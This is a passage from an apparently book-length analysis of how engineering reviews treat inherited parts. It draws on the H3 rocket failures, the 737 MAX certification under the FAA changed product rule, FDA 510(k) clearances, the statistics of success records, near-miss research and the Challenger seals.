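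The engineers had considered the new joint. They had recognised early on that heating finished panels might damage them, but had not identified this particular kind of damage. They thought bubbles in the bond and defects caused by the parts' curved shape were greater risks, and planned trials on the fairing to address these. They made no trial version of the support structure because they judged that the fairing trials would also cover it.

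Most of the fairing's honeycomb, unlike the other structure's, lets heated air escape, and JAXA says this is why the fairing did not develop the same gaps between its splices. The fairing trials would therefore probably not have revealed the fault, however carefully the engineers ran them.

The plan also changed after the engineers first considered the risk of overheating. They divided each splice in two because different factories handled different steps, and put insulation over the gap between the halves to keep the ends warm enough. Nobody recognised that this gap, which was between two heaters, might now overheat.

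Engineers and inspectors could have found the gaps in later checks but did not look for them. In the qualification test, the structure deformed in proportion to the load and returned to its original shape. Engineers normally take this as evidence that a structure is undamaged, so they did not follow the test with a non-destructive inspection, such as an ultrasonic scan of the interior. They also did not load the structure until it broke, because they needed it for other tests. In production, inspectors scanned each panel before bonding but only the bonded joints afterwards, so nobody scanned the skin between the splices after the heating that damaged it. In the model's terms, k for this fault was close to zero.

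The case suggests that the attention a part gets depends more on its ranked risk than on its newness. The two often coincide because new parts usually rank high. But H3 had many new parts, and a new part that ranks below the others can be neglected much as an old one can. One failure cannot show how often this happens, but this one shows that a team can give priority to new technology and still miss a serious fault in it.

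H3 and Genesis also had a similar problem, although their parts differed in age. The Genesis engineers relied on evidence from an earlier spacecraft, and the H3 engineers relied on evidence from a neighbouring structure. The evidence was sound for the hardware it came from, but a difference in the new hardware made it irrelevant to the fault. Asking which object the engineers actually tested would give a reviewer a chance of catching both problems, which would seem like opposites if the reviewer asked only whether a part was new or inherited.

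A subcommittee of Japan's science ministry (MEXT) reviewed JAXA's findings. Its report, *H3 ロケット８号機打上げ失敗の原因究明に係る調査・安全小委員会 報告書* (2026), observes that people tend to respond to such failures by calling for less ambitious designs or more testing. Both can raise costs and make a rocket less competitive, and the subcommittee thought it more effective to identify risks properly. It also suggested rewarding people who find defects. That could help correct the bias in attention, since an engineer who looks into a low-ranked part usually has little to gain.

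JAXA plans to give engineers a checklist of questions, such as how a new manufacturing step affects the steps before and after it. This should help with risks that someone has already thought of. But a checklist can omit risks, just as a fault tree can, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that its users may not notice what is missing. JAXA intends to keep revising the checklist as projects gain experience.

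For its standard missions, JAXA has returned to fastening the panels with bolts, an inherited method with a good record on H-IIA. It still plans to test a full-size bolted structure under vacuum, load and shock before one flies.

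## Finding where the rules send reviewers

A team that gives an inherited part little attention may simply be following the law. In some industries, the regulator requires a full review only of what has changed since it last approved the product. Engineers can supply all the required evidence, and officials can check it, without either group examining an old part. The approval of new airliner versions in the United States is a well-documented example.

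### The changed product rule

An airliner needs a type certificate, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves its design. Manufacturers then revise the design for decades. The FAA certified the original Boeing 737 in 1967 and its twelfth derivative, the 737 MAX, in 2017.

The FAA keeps amending its safety standards, so each revision of a design raises the question of which standards apply. An earlier version of the regulation, reproduced in the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022), generally let the manufacturer choose between the standards in the original certificate and the current ones. The FAA replaced that version in 2000 because, as its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) explains, fewer products were completely new designs and more were old designs with many changes. Under the earlier version, a manufacturer could have kept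 revising an old aircraft without ever meeting newer standards.

The replacement, known as the changed product rule, is section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations. The eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, as of August 2026, requires a manufacturer to show that "the change and areas affected by the change" meet current standards. The manufacturer may use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that the change does not affect the part in question, or that meeting the current standard would be impractical or add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold.

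If a design feature is so unusual that existing standards don't adequately cover it, the FAA writes special conditions that the manufacturer must also meet. Under the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a manufacturer must apply for a new certificate if its changes are so extensive that the FAA would need to investigate almost the whole design again.

The 2000 rule referred to the "changed product", which could have meant the entire aircraft. The FAA revised this requirement in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012), and its 2013 document of the same title explains that the aim had always been to evaluate a change and its effects, not to certify the whole product again. The limit on what reviewers examine is therefore deliberate.

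### Who does the reviewing

The FAA also delegates much of the work to manufacturers. It authorises some Boeing employees to approve documents on its behalf and to decide whether a design complies with the standards. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers, for all of Boeing's airliner programmes.

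With so few engineers, the FAA has to choose which items to examine itself. Other authorities publish criteria for this choice, typically how critical an item is, how novel it is and what past experience has shown. The panel could not tell how the FAA and Boeing chose. At the start of the MAX project, the FAA delegated the acceptance of about 40 per cent of the certification plans, and more as the project went on. It first kept the safety documents related to the flight-control function that later contributed to both crashes, but then delegated those too.

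Delegation is common around the world, and the panel did not think it was unsafe in itself. But the panel believed the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying this function.

### A new function on an old aircraft

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. One analyst estimated the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. The new engines were larger, and because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings.

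This altered how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. In a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, the control column became easier to pull back, when the force should have changed smoothly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then added MCAS, software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large adjustable surface at the tail.

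Boeing had already used a version of MCAS on a military tanker based on its 767. The first version for the MAX, like the tanker's, worked only at high speeds. During flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The safety assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, which included only the high-speed values, but the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing had concluded that high speed was the critical case and that the assessment needed no update.

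MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a false reading from one sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people.

### The sensor outside the review

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing's paper on how the MAX differed from the previous 737 listed 201 significant changes, 94 of them to the aircraft's systems, and briefly mentioned MCAS. The FAA found the aircraft to be a significant change, so current standards applied unless Boeing obtained an exception. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule.

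Even so, the rule did not direct anyone to the angle-of-attack sensors, because Boeing had not changed them and none of its changes affected them. But a sensor could affect MCAS, which could now move the stabiliser in response to a false reading. The panel therefore recommended that reviewers also examine "areas affecting a change".

The sensor was no more likely to fail than before, but its failure could now cause a much greater loss. Under the earlier model of review hours, it should have received more review for that reason alone. A rule that sends reviewers only to changed parts will miss this kind of increase in risk.

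Boeing had analyzed combined failures, but for angle of attack the analysis covered only what engineers considered the worst case, in which one sensor gave no reading and the other gave a false one. They had already rated that case as catastrophic, so they did not update the analysis when they added MCAS. As a result, the analysis did not cover a false reading from one sensor while both were still operating, which requires only one failure.

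The paperwork made the gap harder to see. Many of the documents Boeing submitted were revisions of documents for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. Boeing never assessed the safety of MCAS as one complete function. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes a draft FAA review, written after the Lion Air crash, which found that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from the safety assessment alone.

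### Four seconds to respond

Boeing also inherited an assumption about pilots. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Manufacturers seem to have used these figures in design as well. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, and Boeing expected a pilot to be able to overcome that much movement.

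The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting these times. The three-second figure dates back decades (the panel cites guidance from 1968), to when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which malfunction is coming, unlike airline pilots on an ordinary flight. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance suggests, even when they expected the event.

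Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. A company that kept the usual figure did not have to defend it, even if it was wrong for its aircraft. Boeing had reason to doubt the figure, because in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing never shared this finding with the FAA, its customers or MAX pilots.

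The engineers also assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to balanced flight after each. This was plausible. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft and landed safely after a third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. On the fatal flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times while the crew also dealt with several other warnings.

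### What the documents show about intent

In spring 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss what to call MCAS. According to an email summarising the meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The employees planned to use the name MCAS inside the company but describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moves the stabiliser. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. A company database entry on the same issue included a complaint that every new "buzzword" meant costs for Boeing and the airlines.

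The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that Boeing intentionally tried to keep MCAS from being defined as new. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and called it new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators, and that it is technically part of the speed trim system. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and its Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

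Boeing's engineers may also have sincerely believed that MCAS was nothing new. They told the Joint Authorities Technical Review that they did not see it as "new or novel", partly because it already operated on the tanker. The panel disagreed, because the MAX's version differed from the tanker's in important ways. It also used the stabiliser to change how the control column felt, whereas a stabiliser normally keeps the aircraft in balance. The panel thought that FAA staff who fully understood this would probably have asked for a special analysis, and that the analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

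The 2013 emails are good evidence that some employees wanted to avoid the costs of having MCAS treated as new, but weaker evidence that they knew they were concealing a danger, since Boeing had not yet extended MCAS to low speeds. Boeing's conduct in 2016 is harder to excuse. On 30 March, hours after senior managers approved the low-speed redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

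It is unclear how much Boeing's description of MCAS mattered. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had presented it as a modification to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions, and that the FAA therefore did not emphasise it in certification. But the FAA had few engineers and fragmented documents, so it might have missed the problem however Boeing had described MCAS.

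### The incentive to call new things old

When novelty brings extra review, developers save money by describing a new thing as a version of an old one. They usually do this before the review that would show whether the differences matter.

Even a developer that wants to prevent accidents can have this incentive. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that treating MCAS as new would have cost $100 million in extra review and training. That work would have saved Boeing money on average if it reduced the chance of such a loss by more than about 0.5 percentage points, or one in 190. A company that expected a reduction of only one in 10,000 would have considered it a waste of money. Overconfidence in the old design and the wish to save money therefore reinforce each other.

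The people choosing the description may also have different incentives than the company. A delay or a new training requirement would quickly count against a project team, while a crash might happen years later or never.

Boeing had the same incentive within the formal rules when it requested an exception on cockpit warnings. Current standards would have required a modern crew-alerting system, which displays faults and helps pilots prioritize them. In a 2012 presentation, a Boeing employee warned that full compliance would bring considerable cost and schedule risk. The plan was to argue that compliance was impractical, with finance staff helping to structure the "cost story". The FAA accepted the argument, and the MAX kept largely the same warnings as the previous 737.

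There was also a safety argument for keeping the warnings the same, because different warnings may confuse pilots who switch between two versions of an aircraft. But that argument depended on MAX pilots already knowing the older 737. Some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX as a new pilot.

Vague rules make favourable descriptions easier to defend. The panel found no clear definition of when a change "affects" another area or when a standard would contribute "materially" to safety. FAA officials disagreed about how to apply the rule.

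### Medical devices cleared by resemblance

The incentive is more direct in medical device regulation. Under the 510(k) procedure, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. An aircraft manufacturer can use similarity to avoid some current standards, but a 510(k) device's entire clearance is based on it. The predicate may itself have been cleared this way, so a new device can depend on a long chain of comparisons.

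Two cohort studies published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023 examined whether a device's risk of recall is related to its predicates. Kadakia and colleagues found that devices were more likely to have a recall in the FDA's most serious category, for faults that could cause serious injury or death, if their predicates had had one. Everhart and colleagues examined how recalls were related to the characteristics of a device's 510(k) submission, including its choice of predicates.

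Inherited faults that the comparison missed could explain this, but there are other possible explanations. Some kinds of device, such as those that keep patients alive, may have more serious recalls in every generation because any fault in them is dangerous. A new device and its predicate often come from the same company, which may have poor quality control or may report problems promptly. A recall can also result from a manufacturing error unrelated to the design. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to trace individual faults from the predicate to the later device.

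The association is still useful for dividing review effort. A reviewer can justify looking more closely at devices with recalled predicates without knowing why they have more recalls. But the association is a poor reason to reject such a device outright, since its designers may have chosen the predicate to correct the fault.

### The case for reviewing only changes

Rules of this kind have a good defence. If the FAA's 24 engineers had to re-examine every part of every derivative aircraft, they would have less time for new engines and software, where faults are more likely.

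A full review for every change would also discourage small improvements. A manufacturer that wanted to fit a better valve might keep the old one if changing it reopened the certification of the whole aircraft. If the rules require a review only of what changes, the manufacturer can improve one part at a time, and the improved part usually has to meet newer standards. The 737 met many updated requirements this way over its fifty years, although some of its design still dates from 1967.

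The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the process worked for separate, self-contained changes but did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes, or how they interacted with existing systems and the crew. It also noted that airliners had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. That record reflects maintenance, training and other factors as well as certification, so it shows only that the process is compatible with very safe flying.

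The panel's members wanted reviewers to assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until someone shows otherwise, and then to match the depth of the assessment to the effect of the change. This would keep much of the saving, because an old part could still get a short review. But the manufacturer would have to give a reason for the short review, and the part being unchanged would not be enough.

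### Reforms since 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew. The requirement would clearly have covered MCAS, whether Boeing called it new or an addition to speed trim. Because it depends on what a system can do, manufacturers have less to gain from describing a system as old.

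In its review of the MAX, the FAA (2022) listed three safety issues with MCAS: its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabiliser. Correcting them made the MAX safer but did not change how reviewers approach the next derivative.

In draft guidance in 2023, the FDA advised manufacturers to choose predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. Such guidance is not binding, and a device can still qualify by resembling an older one.

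In August 2026 the changed product rule in the eCFR still covered "the change and areas affected by the change", without the addition the panel's members had recommended. The FAA can alter its guidance without amending the rule, so officials may now apply these words more broadly. Read literally, however, the rule still does not require a manufacturer to re-examine an unchanged sensor when a new function begins to depend on it.

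## Judging what a record of success proves

When a team leaves an old part out of a review, it is usually because the part has worked before. That reason is stronger the more often the part has worked and the more closely those uses resemble the next one. The first flight of Japan's H3 rocket is a useful case because one of the suspected parts had a long and apparently spotless record.

### A rocket whose second stage did not ignite

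H3 lifted off on 7 March 2023 carrying ALOS-3, an Earth-observation satellite. The first stage worked and separated, but the second-stage engine did not ignite. About 14 minutes after lift-off, JAXA sent the command to destroy the rocket because it could no longer reach orbit.

The engine was an improved version of the one on H-IIA. Engineers had kept the ignition equipment essentially the same, including the exciter, which produces the spark, but redesigned the electronics that powered it. H3 had two parallel power channels, A and B, and each would shut off if it detected too much current. H-IIA's power distributor had no such cut-off.

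Both channels shut off just after the engine received the command to ignite. According to JAXA's final report on the failure, *H3 ロケット試験機 1 号機打上げ失敗の原因究明に係る報告書* (2023), the current was still normal about 6 milliseconds after the exciter switched on, but excessive by about 10 milliseconds. A complete short circuit that already existed would have caused an immediate surge, so something must have broken down between those two times.

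### Three possible causes

The investigators could not rule out three scenarios. Two involve the exciter and could also have happened on H-IIA, and the third involves H3's new power controller.

An exciter might have left the factory with too little space between two of its electrical parts. Launch vibration and the shock of stage separation could then have brought them into slight contact. Once the power came on, heat could have turned a weak short circuit into a complete one. A similar fault had occurred at the factory twice in 2019, when poor packing of a coil caused a short circuit to an exciter's case.

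A transistor in the exciter might also have failed. Engineers measured a voltage across it that exceeded its maximum rating. But they could not make an exciter fail this way, even by running a new one beyond its specified life or by repeatedly applying excess voltage. They got short circuits only when they tested transistors separately with a steady voltage above the rating, and some transistors were weaker than others.

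In the scenario specific to H3, a faulty component in channel A let the voltage rise until a diode meant to protect other equipment short-circuited. The resulting current disturbed channel B through the return wiring, and B's diode failed as well. When engineers forced A's diode to fail in a test, the disturbance reached channel B, but B's diode survived.

Investigators of the H3 rocket's failed first flight reproduced parts of the suspected mechanisms, but never the whole failure. According to MEXT's *Conclusion of the H3 Launch Vehicle Test Flight No.1 Failure Investigation* (2023), they decided to correct all the potential causes. JAXA improved the exciter's insulation, added X-ray inspection, chose transistors and resistors that would keep the voltage within the rating, and removed the diodes. H3 reached orbit on its next flight, in February 2024. That success cannot show which potential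 cause was responsible for the failure, because the engineers had dealt with all of them.

### How the record affected the checks

Before H3, 182 exciters of the same design had flown on H-IIA and its larger relative, H-IIB. JAXA reviewed the flight data and found no sign of excessive current.

In *H3ロケット試験機1号機打上げ失敗原因調査状況*, JAXA managers 佐藤 and 岡田 (2023) traced the causes of the missed checks by repeatedly asking why. Engineers did not reassess the transistor because they assumed its original developers had assessed it properly before H-II, H-IIA's predecessor. The factory still used measuring instruments from the exciter's development, and their resolution was too low to reveal the excess voltage. Nobody thought a proven process needed better instruments, and new ones might have introduced problems of their own.

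The engineers had corrected each of the insulation defects and judged that redesigning the exciter would be riskier than leaving it alone. They also believed that the resin holding the parts in place would keep the gaps between them from changing in service, so an insulation test at the factory seemed sufficient.

This argument had some support, since heavily modified modules in the NASA software studies had about as many faults as new ones. But the team could have measured the voltage or X-rayed the finished unit without redesigning the exciter.

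In the diode scenario, engineers had not fully assessed the voltage the diodes might face, partly because simulating a power failure could destroy the test equipment and endanger people. Reliance on past success does not explain this scenario. If the diodes caused the failure, H3's first flight, like its eighth, was mainly a case of a new part that got too little scrutiny.

### What a run of successes can show

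Suppose a part has the same probability p of failing each time, and each use is independent of the others. The probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with such a record, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 182 successes, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.6 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a record this good would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

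The most likely failure rate could be much lower than the limit, but a clean record does not rule out an uncomfortably high one. A part that fails on average once in 200 uses has about a 40 per cent chance of getting through 182 uses without a failure. To support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 uses, a team would need about 3,000 successes without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the uses were alike, but the 182 exciters did not all do the same job. JAXA notes that first-stage exciters operate only before lift-off. They never have to spark after the vibration of ascent and the shock of stage separation, and if one fails, the rocket stays on the ground. H-IIA had flown 46 times and H-IIB nine times, so if each second stage carried one exciter, only about 55 of the 182 had worked in conditions like those on H3. That raises the upper limit to 5.3 per cent.

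The exciters had also changed slightly. The one on H3 contained semiconductor chips that the factory had X-rayed after finding a bad joint in 2020, and a corrected exciter of this kind had flown only once. The improved coil packing had flown three times. Three successes alone give an upper limit of 63 per cent on the chance of failure, which engineers would not accept as a realistic estimate for this part. A team has to decide which earlier units are similar enough to count, because identical units may provide almost no evidence, and much of the evidence from other units with the same name may be irrelevant.

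The results may also not be independent. If the 182 exciters had come from ten production batches, and the units in each batch were either all sound or all defective, the record would amount to ten successes instead of 182, with an upper limit of 26 per cent.

### When the conditions may have changed

Now suppose a part has a failure rate of 0.5 per cent under its old conditions of use. The team thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some relevant condition has changed on the new rocket, and that the part would fail 30 per cent of the time if so. The risk on the next flight is

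0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.005 = 0.0345

or 3.45 per cent. Most of it comes from the possible change, although the change is unlikely.

Further successes on the old rocket can reduce only the 0.5 per cent. Even if they reduced it to zero, the risk would still be 3 per cent. The table compares this evidence with other kinds.

| Further evidence | Risk on the next flight |
|---|---|
| None | 3.45% |
| Any number of successes under the old conditions | At least 3% |
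| A comparison of conditions that lowers the chance of a relevant change to 2% | 1.1% |
| Ten successes on the new rocket | 0.6% |

Ten successes on the new rocket would be stronger evidence than thousands on the old one, because a part that fails 30 per cent of the time is unlikely to work on ten flights in a row. But a team reviewing a part before its first flight on the new rocket does not have those successes yet, and the easiest substitute is to compare the conditions on the two rockets. The past successes of Ariane 5's guidance software, for instance, all came from a rocket with a different trajectory.

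On H3, at least one condition, the shock of stage separation, exceeded the level that engineers had specified for the second-stage equipment. JAXA then ran a full-size separation test, which it had not done during development, and changed the specification. It ruled out the shock as the cause of the failure because tests had shown that the suspect equipment could withstand more, which the exciter's long record could not have shown.

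### When a success was nearly a failure

A near miss is an event that ended well but would have ended in failure if circumstances had been slightly different. Organisations often record near misses simply as successes. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) proposed that people who count a near miss as a success feel safer and then take greater risks.

In one experiment, students, NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Their ratings were similar after a success and a near miss, but significantly worse after a failure. Participants were largely judging the manager by the outcome.

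Other experiments tested whether near misses affect what people do next. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants data about failures but gave only some an extra paragraph about near misses. Those who received the extra paragraph tended to choose the riskier option. The researchers attribute this to a drop in the risk people felt, which they distinguish from the risk people would calculate from the statistics.

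A success is evidence that a part works, so it can be reasonable to feel slightly safer after one. But one success is weak evidence, and the part's condition afterwards may be strong evidence that it is unsafe. Suppose a seal is equally likely to be a good design, which fails on 1 per cent of flights, or a poor one, which fails on 10 per cent. The risk on the next flight is 5.5 per cent. Suppose also that successful flights visibly damage half of the poor seals but only one in twenty of the good ones. A successful flight alone lowers the estimated risk for the following flight to about 5.3 per cent, but a successful flight that leaves visible damage raises it to about 9.1 per cent.

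If a flight succeeds and nobody inspects the seal, the estimated risk falls to 5.3 per cent. If someone inspects it and finds damage, the probability that the design is poor rises from 50 to about 90 per cent, and the estimated risk on the next flight rises to 9.1 per cent. Damage found after a successful flight should therefore make the team much less confident, even though the same flight without an inspection would have made it slightly more confident.

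A later paper, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), suggests that people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. In situations such as an approaching hurricane or an oil rig in the path of a storm, people who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves.

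This supports the original finding in new settings, but two of the three authors also wrote the first paper, so it is not an independent replication. The participants also made choices about described situations. A real project team has more information and more time, and may include someone whose job is to investigate anomalies. It may also have a launch date to meet, which could make the favourable interpretation more attractive.

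Inspection, not luck, caught the exciter's factory defects, so they were not quite near misses in this sense. Catching them gave the team some reason to trust its inspections. The defects were also a sign that the design was hard to build correctly, but the team gave this less weight.

### Whether launch organisations learn more from failure

People may learn too little from near misses, and even less from successes without visible trouble. In *Failing to learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) used data on orbital launches from 1957 to 2004 to test how an organisation's chance of a launch failure changed with its number of past successes and failures. They concluded that organisations learn more effectively from failures than from successes.

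The method has since drawn serious criticism. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder generated artificial records of 1,000 events, each with the same 1 per cent chance of failure. Because the risk never changed, the records contained no learning. But when they applied the usual method to one record with six failures, it produced a statistically significant estimate that each earlier failure had reduced the risk of another by about 3.1 percentage points.

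The error comes partly from the way the method counts events. The events after the second failure, up to and including the third, must be a run of successes with one failure at the end. The same is true between any two consecutive failures, so the risk always seems to build up as successes accumulate and to drop after a failure, and the drop then counts as learning.

The standard significance test is also unsuitable here, because the difference between the running totals of successes and failures drifts at random. When Bennett and Snyder repeated the exercise on 1,000 artificial records, they got false positives far more often than the intended 5 per cent of the time. They are inconsistent about the rate, implying about half the time in one passage but saying in another that the test would correctly find no effect less than 1 per cent of the time.

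Bennett and Snyder list the launch study among those that used this kind of model. They did not reanalyse its data, and they acknowledge that adding variables to a model can weaken or remove the first problem. Their criticism therefore casts doubt on the launch result but does not show that it is wrong. Desai and Madsen returned to launch vehicles in *Take Your Time?* (2022), but studied how the timing of activities affects learning instead.

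Bennett and Snyder applied a different method to liver transplants, looking only at the next few operations after a failure, and found no direct evidence of learning from failure. In some versions of the analysis, a failure made another failure more likely. A surgical team may not resemble a rocket manufacturer, which can spend months investigating one loss. But Bennett and Snyder point out that fieldwork inside organisations also casts doubt on whether they reliably learn from failure. Executives told the researcher Amy Edmondson that only about 2 to 5 per cent of failures in their organisations deserved blame, but that people treated 70 to 90 per cent as if they did. As a result, many failures go unreported.

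It is therefore still uncertain whether organisations learn more, on average, from failure than from success. In the H3 case, nobody measured the transistor's voltage until a failure prompted them to, although it had presumably been too high on many successful flights.

### The Challenger seals

The best-known account of engineers misreading a run of successes is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint.

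Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, based the joint on that of the Titan III rocket, which had a very good record. Titan's joint had one O-ring, and Thiokol added a second as a backup, which seemed to make a reliable design even safer. But Thiokol had to lengthen part of the joint to fit the second ring, and the longer joint bent more under pressure. In a 1977 test, pressure pulled the sealing surfaces slightly apart, although the designers had expected it to press them together. NASA also planned to reuse the booster casings, whereas Titan's were used only once. Titan's record therefore came from a joint that differed in ways that affected the seal.

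After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the main O-rings, although the design did not allow for any erosion. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a sequence that then repeated. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle flew again, and its safe return became part of the evidence for accepting similar damage next time.

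The engineers and managers gradually accepted worse problems. They first accepted some erosion of the main ring, and later gas leaking past it. In 1985 engineers found that gas had burned through the main ring in a nozzle joint and begun to erode the backup. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. On her account, they mostly followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Each decision looked reasonable because it differed only a little from the one before.

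The joint then faced a launch in colder weather than any it had survived. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. After NASA managers challenged the recommendation, Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The air temperature at launch was 36°F.

The participants had discussed temperature mainly by comparing the flights with damaged seals, some of which had taken place in warm weather. As with accident reports, these cases were misleading without the total number of flights. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. It found signs of seal trouble on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but on every colder launch.

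### Objections to Vaughan's account

The commission put more emphasis on the managers. It concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. On this reading, the engineers had recognised the danger, and the main problem that night was who had the authority to decide. The sociologist Charles Perrow similarly objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture leaves too little room for power.

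Some engineers had also never come to regard the damage as normal. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his superiors that the seals could cause a catastrophe with loss of human life. But the following month, Thiokol advised NASA that it was safe to keep flying while engineers worked on the problem. That advice fits Vaughan's account better, because it shows that the company's official position stayed the same after a clear internal warning, though it does not show that everyone involved believed that position.

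The two readings are partly compatible. Years of successful flights with damaged seals made a request to stop look unusual, and pressure to launch gave managers a reason to demand strong proof from the people making it. But the remedies differ, because better analysis of past flights would help engineers who misjudge the risk but do little for those who judge it correctly and are overruled.

Vaughan also based her account on a single disaster, and she knew the outcome when she studied it. NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after accepting damage from falling foam for years, which suggests that Challenger was not unique. But two accidents cannot show how often accepting an anomaly is a mistake.

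### Successes do not measure margin

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If those flights had been alike and independent, the upper limit on the risk, at 95 per cent confidence, would have been about 12 per cent per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100, mostly from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from management. Flight experience alone could not have justified either estimate, and justifying management's would have required about 300,000 successful flights.

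Feynman also criticised officials' claim that the damaged seals had a safety factor of three. They based it on an earlier flight in which gas had eroded an O-ring a third as deep as the cut that had made such a ring fail in a test. Feynman objected that the design did not allow for any erosion, so the damage was a sign that something was wrong. Nobody fully understood what determined the depth of the erosion, so it could have been much deeper on the next flight.

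A margin is the difference between what a part can withstand and what it will meet in service. Suppose two brackets have each carried loads of up to 50 kilonewtons on 100 flights. One would break at 55 kilonewtons and the other at 150. Their records are identical, but the weaker one would break on a new rocket that applies 60. More flights at 50 would not show which bracket has the larger margin, but a test at higher loads would. An inspection might too, if the weaker bracket had begun to crack.

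The bracket's record justifies confidence that it will carry 50 kilonewtons again, if it has not worn or changed. Using the same record as evidence that it can carry 60 is overconfident, even if the bracket would hold. The engineers who trusted H3's exciter had good evidence that exciters of that design usually spark, but no comparable evidence that the transistor was operating within its rating, and it was in fact exceeding it.

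## Comparing the old conditions of use with the new

Space agencies and their contractors have published several procedures for comparing a part's old conditions of use with its new ones and deciding what to retest.

### The steps of an inheritance review

After the loss of Mars Observer, JPL's engineers recommended that every inheritance review answer four questions, which NASA recorded with the lesson from that loss. Does the inherited item suit the new spacecraft, its environment and its qualification requirements? Are the planned design changes necessary, and do they suit the mission? Does the item need more testing? Do its known problems create a risk for the new project? JPL already held such reviews, so the recommendation refined an existing practice.

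A team has to recover an inherited part's original requirements and assumptions, list what has changed, decide what to retest, and record the limits on the part's use.

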